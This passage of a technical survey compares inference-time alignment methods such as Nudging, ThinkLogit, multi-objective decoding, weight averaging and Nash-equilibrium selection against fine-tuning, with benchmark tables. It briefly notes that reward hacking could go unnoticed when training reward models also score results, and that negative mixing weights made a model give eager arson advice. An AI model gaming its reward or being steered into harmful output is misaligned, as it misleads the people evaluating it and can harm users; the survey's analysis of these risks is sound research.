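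A small aligned model and its untuned version can also be used to score text instead of changing the large model's logits. In *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the large model generates several short continuations, and the search keeps those with the highest probability under the aligned small model relative to the untuned one. This works even when the large and small models have different vocabularies, whereas adding logits requires a shared one. The method raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was already aligned, from 34.4% to 37.9% against GPT-4 Turbo, although the small models won only about 10% on their own.

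### Handing over when the base model is uncertain

Nudging, the method of Fei and colleagues, needs no small base model and does no arithmetic on logits. It uses the link between uncertainty and disagreement directly:

1. The base model writes as long as its most likely next token has a probability above a threshold. The recommended setting is 0.3 or 0.4.
2. When the probability falls below the threshold, the small aligned model reads the question and the answer so far and drafts up to 16 tokens.
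3. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the decoder adds all of it and stops. Otherwise it adds only the first word.
4. The base model resumes. If it is still below the threshold at the next token, the small model supplies another word.

The decoder inserts whole words because fragments caused errors. After the token "Sure", for example, Llama 2 often added "ly" to make "Surely", and its answers got worse. Whole words also help models from different families work together, since each family splits words into tokens differently.

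In one test question, an apple is cut into 8 slices. Doxa eats 1, her sister eats 1 more than Doxa, and her brother eats 1 more than her sister. Llama-2-70b added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered that they ate 3 slices in total. When guided by Llama-2-7b-chat, it began with "Great, let's solve this problem step by step", counted 1, 2 and 3 slices, and answered 6.

A fixed threshold misses errors that the base model makes with high confidence. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the large base model gives the wrong year a probability of 0.71, so Nudging would leave it in place, while adding logits would correct it. Fei and colleagues still found that Nudging beat proxy-tuning by about 5 to 10 points on average in all three families. Their version of proxy-tuning used only each model's 100 most likely tokens, which may have weakened it.

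They tested Nudging on 13 tasks. Eleven had definite answers, and the other two measured responses to open-ended instructions and safety. The average scores on the eleven, in per cent, were:

| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Guided base | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b, Llama-2-7b-chat | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b, Gemma-2-2b-it | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
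| OLMo-7b, OLMo-1b-instruct | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

GPT-4o rated the guided models close to the large aligned ones on open-ended instructions. The most striking result was on GSM8K, where OLMo-7b guided by OLMo-1b-instruct scored 24.2%, ten points above OLMo-7b-instruct. The guide changed fewer than 9% of the tokens.

### The strength of the fine-tuned comparison

The averages for Llama 2 and OLMo suggest that a small guide can replace fine-tuning, but the guided model lost to the large aligned model in all three families on four tasks: school science questions (ARC-Challenge), everyday common sense, working out dates and judging statements about sports. It lost by 2 to 11 points on common sense and by 5 to 15 on sports.

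Gemma 2 had the strongest aligned model, Gemma-2-27b-it, which beat the guided model on nine of eleven tasks. The guided model was 11 points behind on GSM8K, 8 on MMLU and 20 on questions about dates. It won only on two artificial puzzles, joining the last letters of words and tracking a flipped coin. Without those puzzles, it averages 71.6%, against 80.6% for Gemma-2-27b-it. The guided Llama 2 model has a narrow lead overall, but without the puzzles it trails the aligned one, 60.0% to 61.6%.

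The puzzle scores may be a poor measure of ability. Gemma-2-27b-it got only 11.3% on the coin puzzle, a yes-or-no problem on which guessing should give about 50%. Llama-3-70b-instruct got 2.7% on the letter puzzle because it wrote the letters in capitals, and Fei and colleagues found that it would have scored 94% if they had ignored case. A guided model can outscore an unguided one on such a task by writing its answer in the form the grader expects.

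OLMo-7b-instruct was a weak baseline for arithmetic. It scored 14.1% on GSM8K, below its base model's 18.8%, so part of the guided model's ten-point gain came from avoiding damage that fine-tuning had done. The guided OLMo model's overall lead over the aligned one depends on a single task, another set of arithmetic problems called MultiArith, where the guided model scored 71.1% and the aligned one 32.8%.

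Fei and colleagues also paired models from different families. Gemma-2-27b guided by Llama-2-7b-chat scored 65.3% on GSM8K and 67.0% on MMLU, while Llama-2-70b-chat scored 48.5% and 57.4%. This is useful for someone who has an old aligned model and wants to use a newer base model right away. But Gemma-2-27b is also a generation newer than Llama-2-70b-chat, and its fine-tuned version, Gemma-2-27b-it, scored 85.4% and 75.1%. Even Gemma-2-2b-it scored 63.8% on GSM8K by itself.

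With Llama 3, which its developers trained specifically for mathematics, code and reasoning, Nudging often did worse than the small guide model alone. Llama-3-8b-instruct scored 73.3% on GSM8K by itself but 68.5% when it guided Llama-3-70b. The fine-tuned 70-billion-weight model scored 82.8%. When fine-tuning teaches skills, those skills can be lost if a model that hasn't been fine-tuned writes most of the answer.

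Later training has moved further in that direction. Ai2 trained *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* (2025) with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using data designed to improve GSM8K and MATH scores as well as conversation. A small guide can now contribute more, but the large fine-tuned models it would have to replace have also improved.

### Bringing variety back to an aligned model

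Alignment may also remove some of the variety in a base model's answers. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) compared Llama-3-8B with its aligned version by asking each for ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts. The base model gave about 8.1 answers with distinct meanings and the aligned model 2.6, but a reward model scored the aligned model's answers higher, at 7.6 against 1.3.

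BACo switches between the base model and the aligned model as it generates text. The best version uses the aligned model for punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, it uses the base model when that model is uncertain and the aligned model otherwise, which is the reverse of Nudging. Both rules make sense because many continuations are plausible at uncertain positions. Nudging uses the aligned model there to improve quality, while BACo uses the base model to increase variety. Raising the confidence threshold below which BACo uses the base model gives that model more of the text.

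Wang and colleagues varied each method's settings and measured the area under the resulting curve of diversity against quality. Across three kinds of open-ended task, BACo scored 0.403, Nudging 0.261, and the aligned model at different temperatures 0.186. Four human annotators also found BACo's answers more varied than the aligned model's in 79% of comparisons on one dataset and 64% on another, and they rated BACo's answers higher in quality.

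Even random switching between the models produces some of the measured gain. On one dataset, it scored 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best rule. But random switching mostly varied the wording and did much worse on measures of meaning. Pairing two aligned Llama models under the same rule brought almost no benefit, with a score of 0.014. When the threshold favoured the base model too strongly, answers tended to stop early because either model could end them. Nudging avoids this because only the guide can end the answer.

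BACo needs a full-size aligned model, so it adds to fine-tuning instead of replacing it. Wang and colleagues compared it only with other decoding methods, so it is unclear whether training a model to produce varied outputs would work better.

### Passing on long reasoning

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they try alternatives, check results and go back to correct mistakes. Developers usually teach this behavior with reinforcement learning or distillation. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025; published in an ACL conference volume in July 2026) introduces ThinkLogit, a method meant to transfer the behavior from a small model to a large one with the logit rule of emulated fine-tuning. The large model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's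 R1 model.

They compared it with two 32-billion-weight models that other teams had fully fine-tuned. s1.1-32B was trained on 1,000 examples and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 800,000. The table shows some of their scores, in per cent, and the average over all six tests.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guide alone | 16.2 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 33.1 |
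| Large model alone | 14.6 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Large model, guided | 22.5 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 42.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 32.9 | 51.9 | 58.0 | 51.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.8 | 55.6 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

The guided model outscored both the small model and the large one on every test, so this is one of the better demonstrations that two fixed models can do more together than either can alone. It gained 7.5 points over the large model, or 21.5% in relative terms, and the paper emphasises the percentage. That gain is 45% of the one from the fine-tuned model s1.1-32B and 30% of the one from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is also fine-tuned. Every answer had to end within 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered the fine-tuned models' scores because they tend to write long answers.

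The comparison with s1.1-32B weakens the case for avoiding training, because fine-tuning on 1,000 examples produced more than twice the gain of guidance without being expensive. Fine-tuning still requires several large GPUs and access to the weights, so guidance remains useful for people who lack either.

Longer text alone does not explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues forced a related model to continue by replacing its end marker with "Wait", it often repeated itself, and longer outputs did not raise accuracy further. The guided model used many more words associated with checking and backtracking. Word counts cannot show whether the checks were sound, but the increase, together with the higher accuracy, suggests that some of the habit of checking had transferred.

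Zhang and colleagues also trained the guide on 10,000 pairs of right and wrong mathematical solutions, taken from its own answers and the large model's. This raised the average gain to 24.2%. Most of the extra improvement was in mathematics, and the score on code fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. A guide trained for one domain may therefore need more training for another, which guidance was supposed to avoid.

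### What the large model gains from its guide

Format transfers most reliably from the small model to the large one. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs, a format the large base models were unlikely to use otherwise. When the small model guided them, the large models used it in more than 99.7% of answers.

The small model's tone and tendency to refuse also transfer to the large one. The words that proxy-tuning promoted most on TruthfulQA included those in "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Stronger guidance made answers more truthful, but beyond a fairly low setting it also made them less informative, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often. Fei and colleagues warn that a harmful small model could steer a large one in the same way.

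A second model may not be necessary. With three example exchanges in the prompt, the base Gemma-2-27b averaged 4.45 out of 5 on open-ended instructions, slightly above Nudging's 4.41. But Nudging had a clear advantage on tasks with definite answers, averaging 70.3% against 59.8%.

Guidance affects the tokens that set up a calculation more than the tokens that give its result. Liu and colleagues found that in arithmetic solutions, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left of an equals sign and by 0.056 on the right.

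Specialised skill transfers less well. When Liu and colleagues guided Llama-2-70b with a 7-billion-weight model trained on Python, the guidance closed only about 30% of the gap between Llama-2-70b and the fine-tuned 70-billion-weight code model. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, the small guide solved 53.6% by itself, while the guided model solved 50.6%. New facts can also transfer, but weakly. Training a small model on news articles improved its score on questions about recent events by 8.8 points, and using it to guide GPT-3.5 improved GPT-3.5's score by 2.3 points.

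The size of the guide matters more for skill than for style. Fei and colleagues found that larger guides barely improved Nudging, while larger base models improved it greatly. In long reasoning, Zhang and colleagues raised the gain on AIME 2024 from 7.9 points to 21.2 by replacing a 1.5-billion-weight guide with a 7-billion-weight one. They do not compare this result with the larger guide's own score, so it is unclear how much the 32-billion-weight model added.

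A low score does not always mean that a model lacks a skill. On a task that involves joining the last letters of words, Gemma-2-27b scored 6.7% and its guide 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%. The base model could already do much of the task, since adding example exchanges to the prompt raised its score to 62.0% without a guide.

When neither model can do the task, guidance can make the output worse. Fei and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27b for a sentence of praise in which every word began with Y. The base model produced a repetitive attempt that partly followed the rule, but with a guide it wrote "You are a helpful assistant." ThinkLogit also failed on a geometry problem that required noticing that a family of line segments traces out a curve. The guided model set up the equations correctly but missed the curve, repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens and then guessed.

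## Mixing single-objective models, compared with retraining for each preference

A small guide transfers a single fixed preference, but people often want several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A weighting sets how much each quality counts, for example 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 each for harmlessness and humour. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) trains a model on the weighted sum of the rewards, so every new weighting needs another training run.

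*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to skip those runs, called multi-objective decoding (MOD). Developers train one model per objective, and the decoder mixes the models' probabilities according to the user's weights. MOD is one of the few decoding methods that researchers have compared directly with models retrained for each weighting.

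### From a sum of rewards to a product of probabilities

MOD starts from the same fact as emulated fine-tuning: an aligned model and its reference model together reveal the reward, up to a constant. If q₁ is the model aligned to reward r₁ and p is the reference model, then

r₁ = β × log(q₁/p) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. For two objectives with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, putting w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ back into the formula behind RLHF gives

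q = q₁^w₁ × q₂^w₂ / Z.

The reference model cancels out, so the decoder needs only the aligned models. In practice it takes the weighted average of their logits.

Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, and the models are weighted equally. The products are √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.49 and √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.37, which rescale to about 0.57 and 0.43. MOD picks the most likely token, here the first token, rather than sampling at random. It would pick the second token only if the first model's weight fell below about 0.38.

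### What the theorem assumes

The optimality theorem of Shi and colleagues states that the complete answer with the highest product is the most probable under the reference model among all answers whose weighted reward is at least as high. This follows because any answer with at least as much reward and a higher reference probability would also have a higher product. The theorem does not guarantee any particular level of reward, since it compares the chosen answer only with answers that have at least as much reward.

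Treating a mix of single-objective models as equivalent to retraining assumes that the models share one reference model and one form and strength of penalty, that each is exactly optimal for its own reward, and that the decoder searches over all complete answers. Models from different developers will rarely meet these conditions. If one model was trained with half the penalty strength (β) of another, its reward counts twice as much in the mix, so a user who asks for equal weights gets a ratio of two to one.

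The penalty is also essential to the method. In a simple example, there are two rewards and four possible answers. The first reward gives answer 1 a score of 1 and answer 2 a score of −1, and the second reward does the opposite. Both rewards give answer 3 a score of 0.5 and answer 4 a score of 0. The best compromise is answer 3. But models trained without a penalty would write only answers 1 and 2, so their probabilities would not distinguish answer 3 from answer 4. Shi and colleagues prove that any method that relies only on such models can fail in this way unless the penalty stops an answer's probability from reaching zero, which the KL penalty does but the χ² penalty does not. Developers who drop the KL penalty when they train reasoning models therefore lose the guarantee that those models can be mixed.

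### Mixing tokens and mixing answers

The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole answers, whereas MOD multiplies them one token at a time. Take a question about combining two medicines, with one model trained for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Both start with "You" 60% of the time and with "Ask a pharmacist" 40% of the time. After "You", the helpful model continues with "can" 95% of the time, and the harmless model continues with "cannot" 95% of the time. With equal weights, the probabilities are:

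| Answer | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixing whole answers | Mixing token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| You cannot | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Mixing whole answers favours the answer on which the models agree. But the models also appear to agree on "You" as the first token, and their disagreement appears only at the second. A decoder that always picks the most likely token starts with "You" and can no longer reach the best answer. Keeping the two best openings for one more step would solve this example. The algorithm allows this, but Shi and colleagues kept only one opening in their experiments. They acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce quality.

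Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the same effect with a real model in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the probabilities to find people who are both. Mixing token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because a bland opening such as "a" is likely after either prompt. As a check, they compared each completion's score with the probability GPT-2 gave it after the single prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for mixing whole answers and 0.090 for mixing token by token.

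Chan and colleagues' remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, develops several partial answers in parallel. It weights each one by the models' combined probability for the text so far, then copies the promising ones and drops the weak. With enough partial answers, the result approaches a mixture of the models over whole answers. Chan and colleagues mostly used ten partial answers, on tasks such as arithmetic, database queries and word sorting. They found that approximating the product of the models' probabilities more closely usually went with higher accuracy. Mixtures usually beat the better of their two models, though not on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. These tasks have right answers, so the experiments do not show how much the correction would help with competing preferences.

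### Errors in the models being mixed

No real model is exactly optimal for its reward. Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss, measured in units of β, is at most

2 × e^C × L.

Here L is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that a trained model and its ideal version assign to the same answer. C is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference model to each of these models.

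With L = 0.1 and C = 1, the loss is at most 0.54. With C = 5, the bound rises to about 30, which guarantees very little. Shi and colleagues expect C to be small because developers penalise drift and stop training early. L is harder to keep small because it covers even the worst answer, and small errors add up over that answer's length. A consistent error of 1% per token comes to about 5 over 500 tokens.

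To test mixing with imperfect models, the researchers stopped training three Mistral-7B models early, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They repeated the experiment with four kinds of penalty. Under the usual KL penalty, the equal mixture averaged 59.5 over five qualities, against 59.0 for the best single model. Under two of the other penalties, the mixture scored slightly below the best single model.

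### Averaging the weights instead

*Rewarded soups* (2023) combines the same models with less compute by averaging their weights in the proportions the user wants. This produces a single model of ordinary size, while MOD has to run every model at every token. Averaging requires models with the same architecture and starting point. MOD can combine models that differ in these ways, as long as they split text into the same tokens.

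Averaging models' weights gives different results from averaging their logits, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. Shi and colleagues prove that averaging weights cannot always reach the optimum. Their counterexample has three possible answers, a reward for each, and a tiny two-layer network. If the three models contribute shares a, b and c, which must add up to 1, the averaged network produces the logits a², b² and c². For a user who weights the rewards 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal logits are the same three numbers. Reaching them would take shares of 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged but require shares with an even larger total. Mixing the models' logits in the user's proportions produces the optimal logits.

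*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two adjustable numbers. One reward is highest at (1, 1) and the other at (3, −1), but the second reward falls four times as steeply as the first when the second number moves away from its best value. The best compromise for equal weights is (2, −0.6). Averaging the two solutions gives (2, 0), because an average ignores how steeply each reward falls.

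In another experiment, Shi and colleagues reversed the signs of two sets of weights in the last two layers of a model. The changes cancelled out, so the model behaved exactly as before. Averaging its weights with another model's had worked about as well as MOD before the change, but worked noticeably worse afterward. Nobody would make this change by accident to models from the same starting point.

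### The comparisons of 2024

Most of the original experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 generation. Shi and colleagues varied the weighting in steps of 0.1 and plotted the rewards each method achieved.

For summaries of Reddit posts, Shi and colleagues used PPO to train one model for summary quality and another for faithfulness. MOD's curve generally lay above those of both weight averaging and MORLHF. This is surprising, because in theory exact mixing and exact retraining produce the same policy, so mixing can at best match retraining. Imperfect training of the MORLHF models, which had 100 batches of PPO each, may explain the difference. MOD may also have moved further from the reference model in exchange for more reward. They could not measure this distance, because MOD does not sample from a distribution, so they offered example answers instead. The reward models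 used in training also scored the results, so reward hacking could go unnoticed.

The Helpful Assistant task has rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD clearly beat weight averaging on every pair of objectives, but it fell behind MORLHF on the pair of harmlessness and humour. With all three objectives, the researchers compared it only with weight averaging. They report a 12.8% improvement for equal weights, from 0.39 to 0.44, but the percentage means little because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. MOD's answers were less helpful than the averaged model's, at 0.15 against 0.49, so its lead came from harmlessness and humour.

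Weight averaging won at three of the ten mixed weightings tested, and all three gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. The table gives weighted rewards for six of the ten. Its last column shows the best result from using one of the three single-objective models unmixed, calculated from their published scores.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humour) | MOD | Averaged weights | Best single model |
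|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

The best single model gets a higher weighted reward than both ways of combining the models at all ten weightings. With equal weights, always using the humour model scores 0.65, compared with 0.44 for MOD and an expected 0.41 for sending each prompt to one of the three models at random. This is partly because equal weights give each reward only a third of its usual strength against an unchanged KL penalty. The mixture should therefore stay closer to the reference model, but the scores don't measure that closeness. A user may also want a balanced answer, which a weighted sum does not capture.

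For the Safety Alignment task, Shi and colleagues used DPO on 10,000 comparisons to train one model for better answers and one for safer answers. They compared MOD with MODPO, a retraining method that trains on one preference with DPO while an already aligned model supplies the reward for the other. They report that MODPO did slightly better and argue that MOD's convenience makes up for the gap. The fairest summary of the 2024 results on competing preferences is probably that MOD came close to retraining, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind, in tests that used small models and automatic scores.

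### Combining models with different skills

Shi and colleagues also mixed three models from the Tülu 2 family: a 7-billion-parameter code model and two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one tuned for safety and the other on general feedback. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the models have different starting points and the code model had only supervised fine-tuning. The table lists the mixing weights in the order code, safety, feedback.

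| Model or mixture | Reasoning (BBH) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Toxic output (lower is better) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Feedback model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Mixture 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Mixture 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 35.4 |
| Mixture 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

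The gains in reasoning are evidence for cooperation, since all three mixtures beat every member by at least three points. The last mixture also wrote better code than the code model. But the paper's headline improvement, from 7.9% to 33.3%, compares that mixture with the code model alone, which was the weakest at arithmetic. The feedback model did better at arithmetic than any mixture. With equal weights, the mixture was worse at code than all three of its members, so a user has to test weightings to find a good one. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on all three kinds of data, so it cannot show whether mixing replaces such training.

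### What later work changed

Xie and colleagues retested MOD on Llama-2 7B in 2025. They measured hypervolume, the area between a method's trade-off curve and a fixed point of low reward, so a larger value is better.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Bone Soup | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

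In the retest, MOD no longer had a clear lead over weight averaging. Bone Soup, the new method, also averages weights, but it starts from models trained on mixed rewards, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness. In the example with two numbers, starting from 60/40 mixtures moves the average from (2, 0) to about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the optimum. What the models were trained on mattered more here than whether their weights or logits were mixed. Xie and colleagues compared Bone Soup with MORLHF only on a question-answering task where they did not test MOD, so the retest adds no evidence on how MOD compares with retraining.

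Other successors keep the large model fixed but don't combine separately trained parts. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, argue that separately trained reward models can conflict when a decoder adds up their outputs, so the answer does not match the requested weighting of objectives. They train one small reward model on all the objectives together and give it the weighting as an input. A version with 7 billion parameters can guide a fixed model with 65 billion. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) drops the fixed weighting and steers towards whichever objective the answer currently serves worst.

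The most serious challenge to MOD is a fine-tuning method that also avoids a new training run for every weighting, which was MOD's main advantage over retraining. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model that reads the weighting in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training shifts towards the weightings that the model currently handles worst. Users can then change the weighting as freely as with MOD, and the model runs only once per token.

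On the assistant tasks, this single model matched or exceeded MORLHF. Training it took 8.95 GPU-hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven MORLHF models and 18.53 for the two single-objective models that weight averaging needs. Lee and colleagues did not test MOD, but it would start from the same kind of single-objective models as weight averaging, so training would take about as many GPU-hours. They object that such methods create intermediate trade-offs at inference time without optimising them.

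The single model stayed ahead when its answers were scored by reward models not used in training, while the scores of a rival prompt-based method collapsed. That result also makes the 2024 scores for MOD less reassuring, since several came from the reward models used in training. On the summary task, Lee and colleagues found that their two rewards were nearly independent, so there was little trade-off to manage. MOD beat MORLHF on a very similar task, which may also have been an easy case.

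Lee and colleagues also used Llama-2-7B, so it is uncertain how the methods compare on current models. Their result does not help someone who already has suitable aligned models but cannot train another. For a developer starting from scratch, though, one fine-tuning run now looks cheaper than training several models to mix.

### Objectives that no model was trained for

MOD can serve a new objective only if its reward is close to a weighted sum of the rewards its models were trained on. Suppose the reference model gives answer B a probability of 0.2 and answer C a probability of 0.1, and that a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward each rate B and C equally. Both aligned models then keep B twice as likely as C, and so does their weighted product, because the weights add up to 1. If a new user cares about legal accuracy and only C is legally accurate, no choice of weights will make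 C more likely than B.

Negative weights extend this range, but only towards the opposite of a trained objective. Shi and colleagues gave their helpful model a weight of 5 and their harmless model a weight of −4, and the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 for the helpful model alone to −14.88. When asked about setting fire to a house, the mixture gave eager advice, while the averaged model repeated a single word. Training a harmless model therefore also makes it possible to produce a harmful mixture during decoding, but it does not add legal accuracy or any other quality that the original rewards left out.

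## Preferences that are unknown or that no single score can express

Mixing aligned models depends on rewards that developers have already defined. Sometimes no suitable reward exists, because people's choices do not fit any single score. In other cases a reward exists, but the system has to learn it from labelled examples or infer it from what a user says.

### When majorities go in circles

Under the Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use, answers A and B with scores s_A and s_B satisfy

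chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

The formula requires preferences to be consistent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C even more often.

A group of people may not behave like this, even when every member does. Suppose a third of the group ranks three answers A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match the first two results, A must score 0.69 points above B, and B 0.69 above C. That would put A 1.39 points above C and predict that A wins 80% of their comparisons, but it wins only 33%. The best fit to all three results gives the answers equal scores and predicts a tie for every pair, so small errors in the reward model decide which answer best-of-N returns.

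If a system always gives the same answer, two thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative. The balanced solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against this mixture, A ties with itself, beats B two times in three and loses to C two times in three, so it wins half of its comparisons, as do B and C.

### Alignment as a game between two policies

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) look for this kind of balance without changing the model's weights. They imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy and draw an answer from it. A player's payoff is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers that player's answer. At the Nash equilibrium, each player uses a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models towards such an equilibrium.

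The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the highest win rate any rival can achieve against the policy, minus the policy's own lowest win rate against any rival. In the example, always answering A has a gap of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the equal mixture has a gap of zero.

Their first algorithm, Best-of-Nash, works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the fixed model.
2. For every pair of answers, use a preference model to estimate how often people would prefer one to the other.
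3. Solve a linear program for the probabilities over the N answers that give the best worst-case win rate against any of them.
4. Draw the final answer with those probabilities.

Solving the linear program becomes slow when N is large. Nash Mirror Descent starts with the same samples and comparisons but replaces the program with repeated small adjustments:

1. Give all N answers equal probability.
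2. Calculate each answer's win rate against the current mixture.
3. Multiply each answer's stored probability by exp(win rate/β), rescale, and store the result for the next round. Apply the same multiplication once more to get the next mixture.
4. After a set number of rounds, average the mixtures.

If half of the sampled answers are A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C, then C wins 54% of its comparisons with the mixture, A wins 50% and B wins 46%. The probability of C therefore rises first. As C becomes more common, B wins more often, and averaging over the rounds evens out these swings.

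### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on the preference model's typical error, ε, measured on pairs of answers from the fixed model. It also depends on universal coverage, C, the highest coverage coefficient any policy could have. A policy could always give the fixed model's least likely answer, so C equals one divided by that answer's probability.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3 × ε × C if it draws at least 4 × ln(2/ε) × C answers. For Nash Mirror Descent, the limit is 5 × ε × C. They also construct problems in which every method has a gap of at least about 0.35 × ε × C. In these problems, one answer narrowly beats all the others according to the preference model, but it may actually lose narrowly to one of them, and no algorithm can determine whether it does from the model's output.

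Poor coverage is therefore more harmful here than with a single reward, where Huang and colleagues' lower bound grows only with the square root of their coverage coefficient.

The guarantee is informative when there are few possible answers. With three equally likely answers and an ε of 0.05, 45 draws guarantee a duality gap of at most 0.45. But C is at least as large as the number of possible answers, which is enormous even for short texts. The duality gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for real text. With the same ε and the 64 draws used in the main experiments, the condition holds only if the model has at most four possible answers, so the case for the method has to depend on its experimental results.

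### How close the game comes to fine-tuning

The main experiments used LLaMA3-SFT, which has 8 billion weights, and a preference model of the same size. For each of 100 prompts per dataset, the researchers drew 64 answers, which makes 2,016 pairs to compare. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the chosen answer against a reference answer from the dataset. It judged the two answers in both orders, and a disagreement between the verdicts counted as a draw. The table gives win rates in per cent, counting a draw as half a win. The last column shows results for Borda best-of-N, a simpler rule that picks the answer with the highest average win rate against the other samples.

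| Dataset | Fixed model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

Selection clearly helps on all three datasets. Hosseini and colleagues report that their methods match a fine-tuned model, LLaMA3-DPO, on TLDR. They omitted this comparison on the other two datasets because LLaMA3-DPO had been trained on them, which they considered unfair. Those comparisons would be more informative about whether selection can replace fine-tuning. The TLDR result shows that selection can match, on summaries, a model tuned mainly for something else.

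In a second, more direct comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on HelpSteer2 with Nash-MD, which trains toward the same kind of equilibrium, and used the same preference model for training and selection. The model's win rate was 34.2% before fine-tuning and 41.5% after, compared with 50.5% for Best-of-Nash and 52.0% for Nash Mirror Descent. Training mostly turned losses into draws, while selection more than doubled the share of outright wins.

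This is a good result for selection, but the fine-tuned model was a weak baseline. It was very small and trained on the data only once, and Hosseini and colleagues limit their conclusion to that scale and training budget. The preference model was also about 13 times the size of the model whose answers it selected. Neither comparison tested selection among 64 answers from the fine-tuned model, and there was no fine-tuned comparison on UltraFeedback.

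The experiments also give some idea of how much is lost by using a single score. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same starting model on the same HelpSteer2 data. With 128 answers per prompt, selection by reward raised the win rate from 47.0% to 64.0%, while Best-of-Nash raised it to 68.0%, so a single score was enough for most of the improvement.

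The results for Borda best-of-N are close because its choice beat every other answer in 73.8% of the sets of 64 answers that the researchers checked, and in those sets the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. In the remaining sets, its choice failed to beat at least one other answer. This may reflect real cycles in what people want, but it may also reflect mistakes by the preference model, since no people took part in the comparisons.

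Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning remains necessary where the fixed model gives good answers negligible probability.

### Learning a reward from examples

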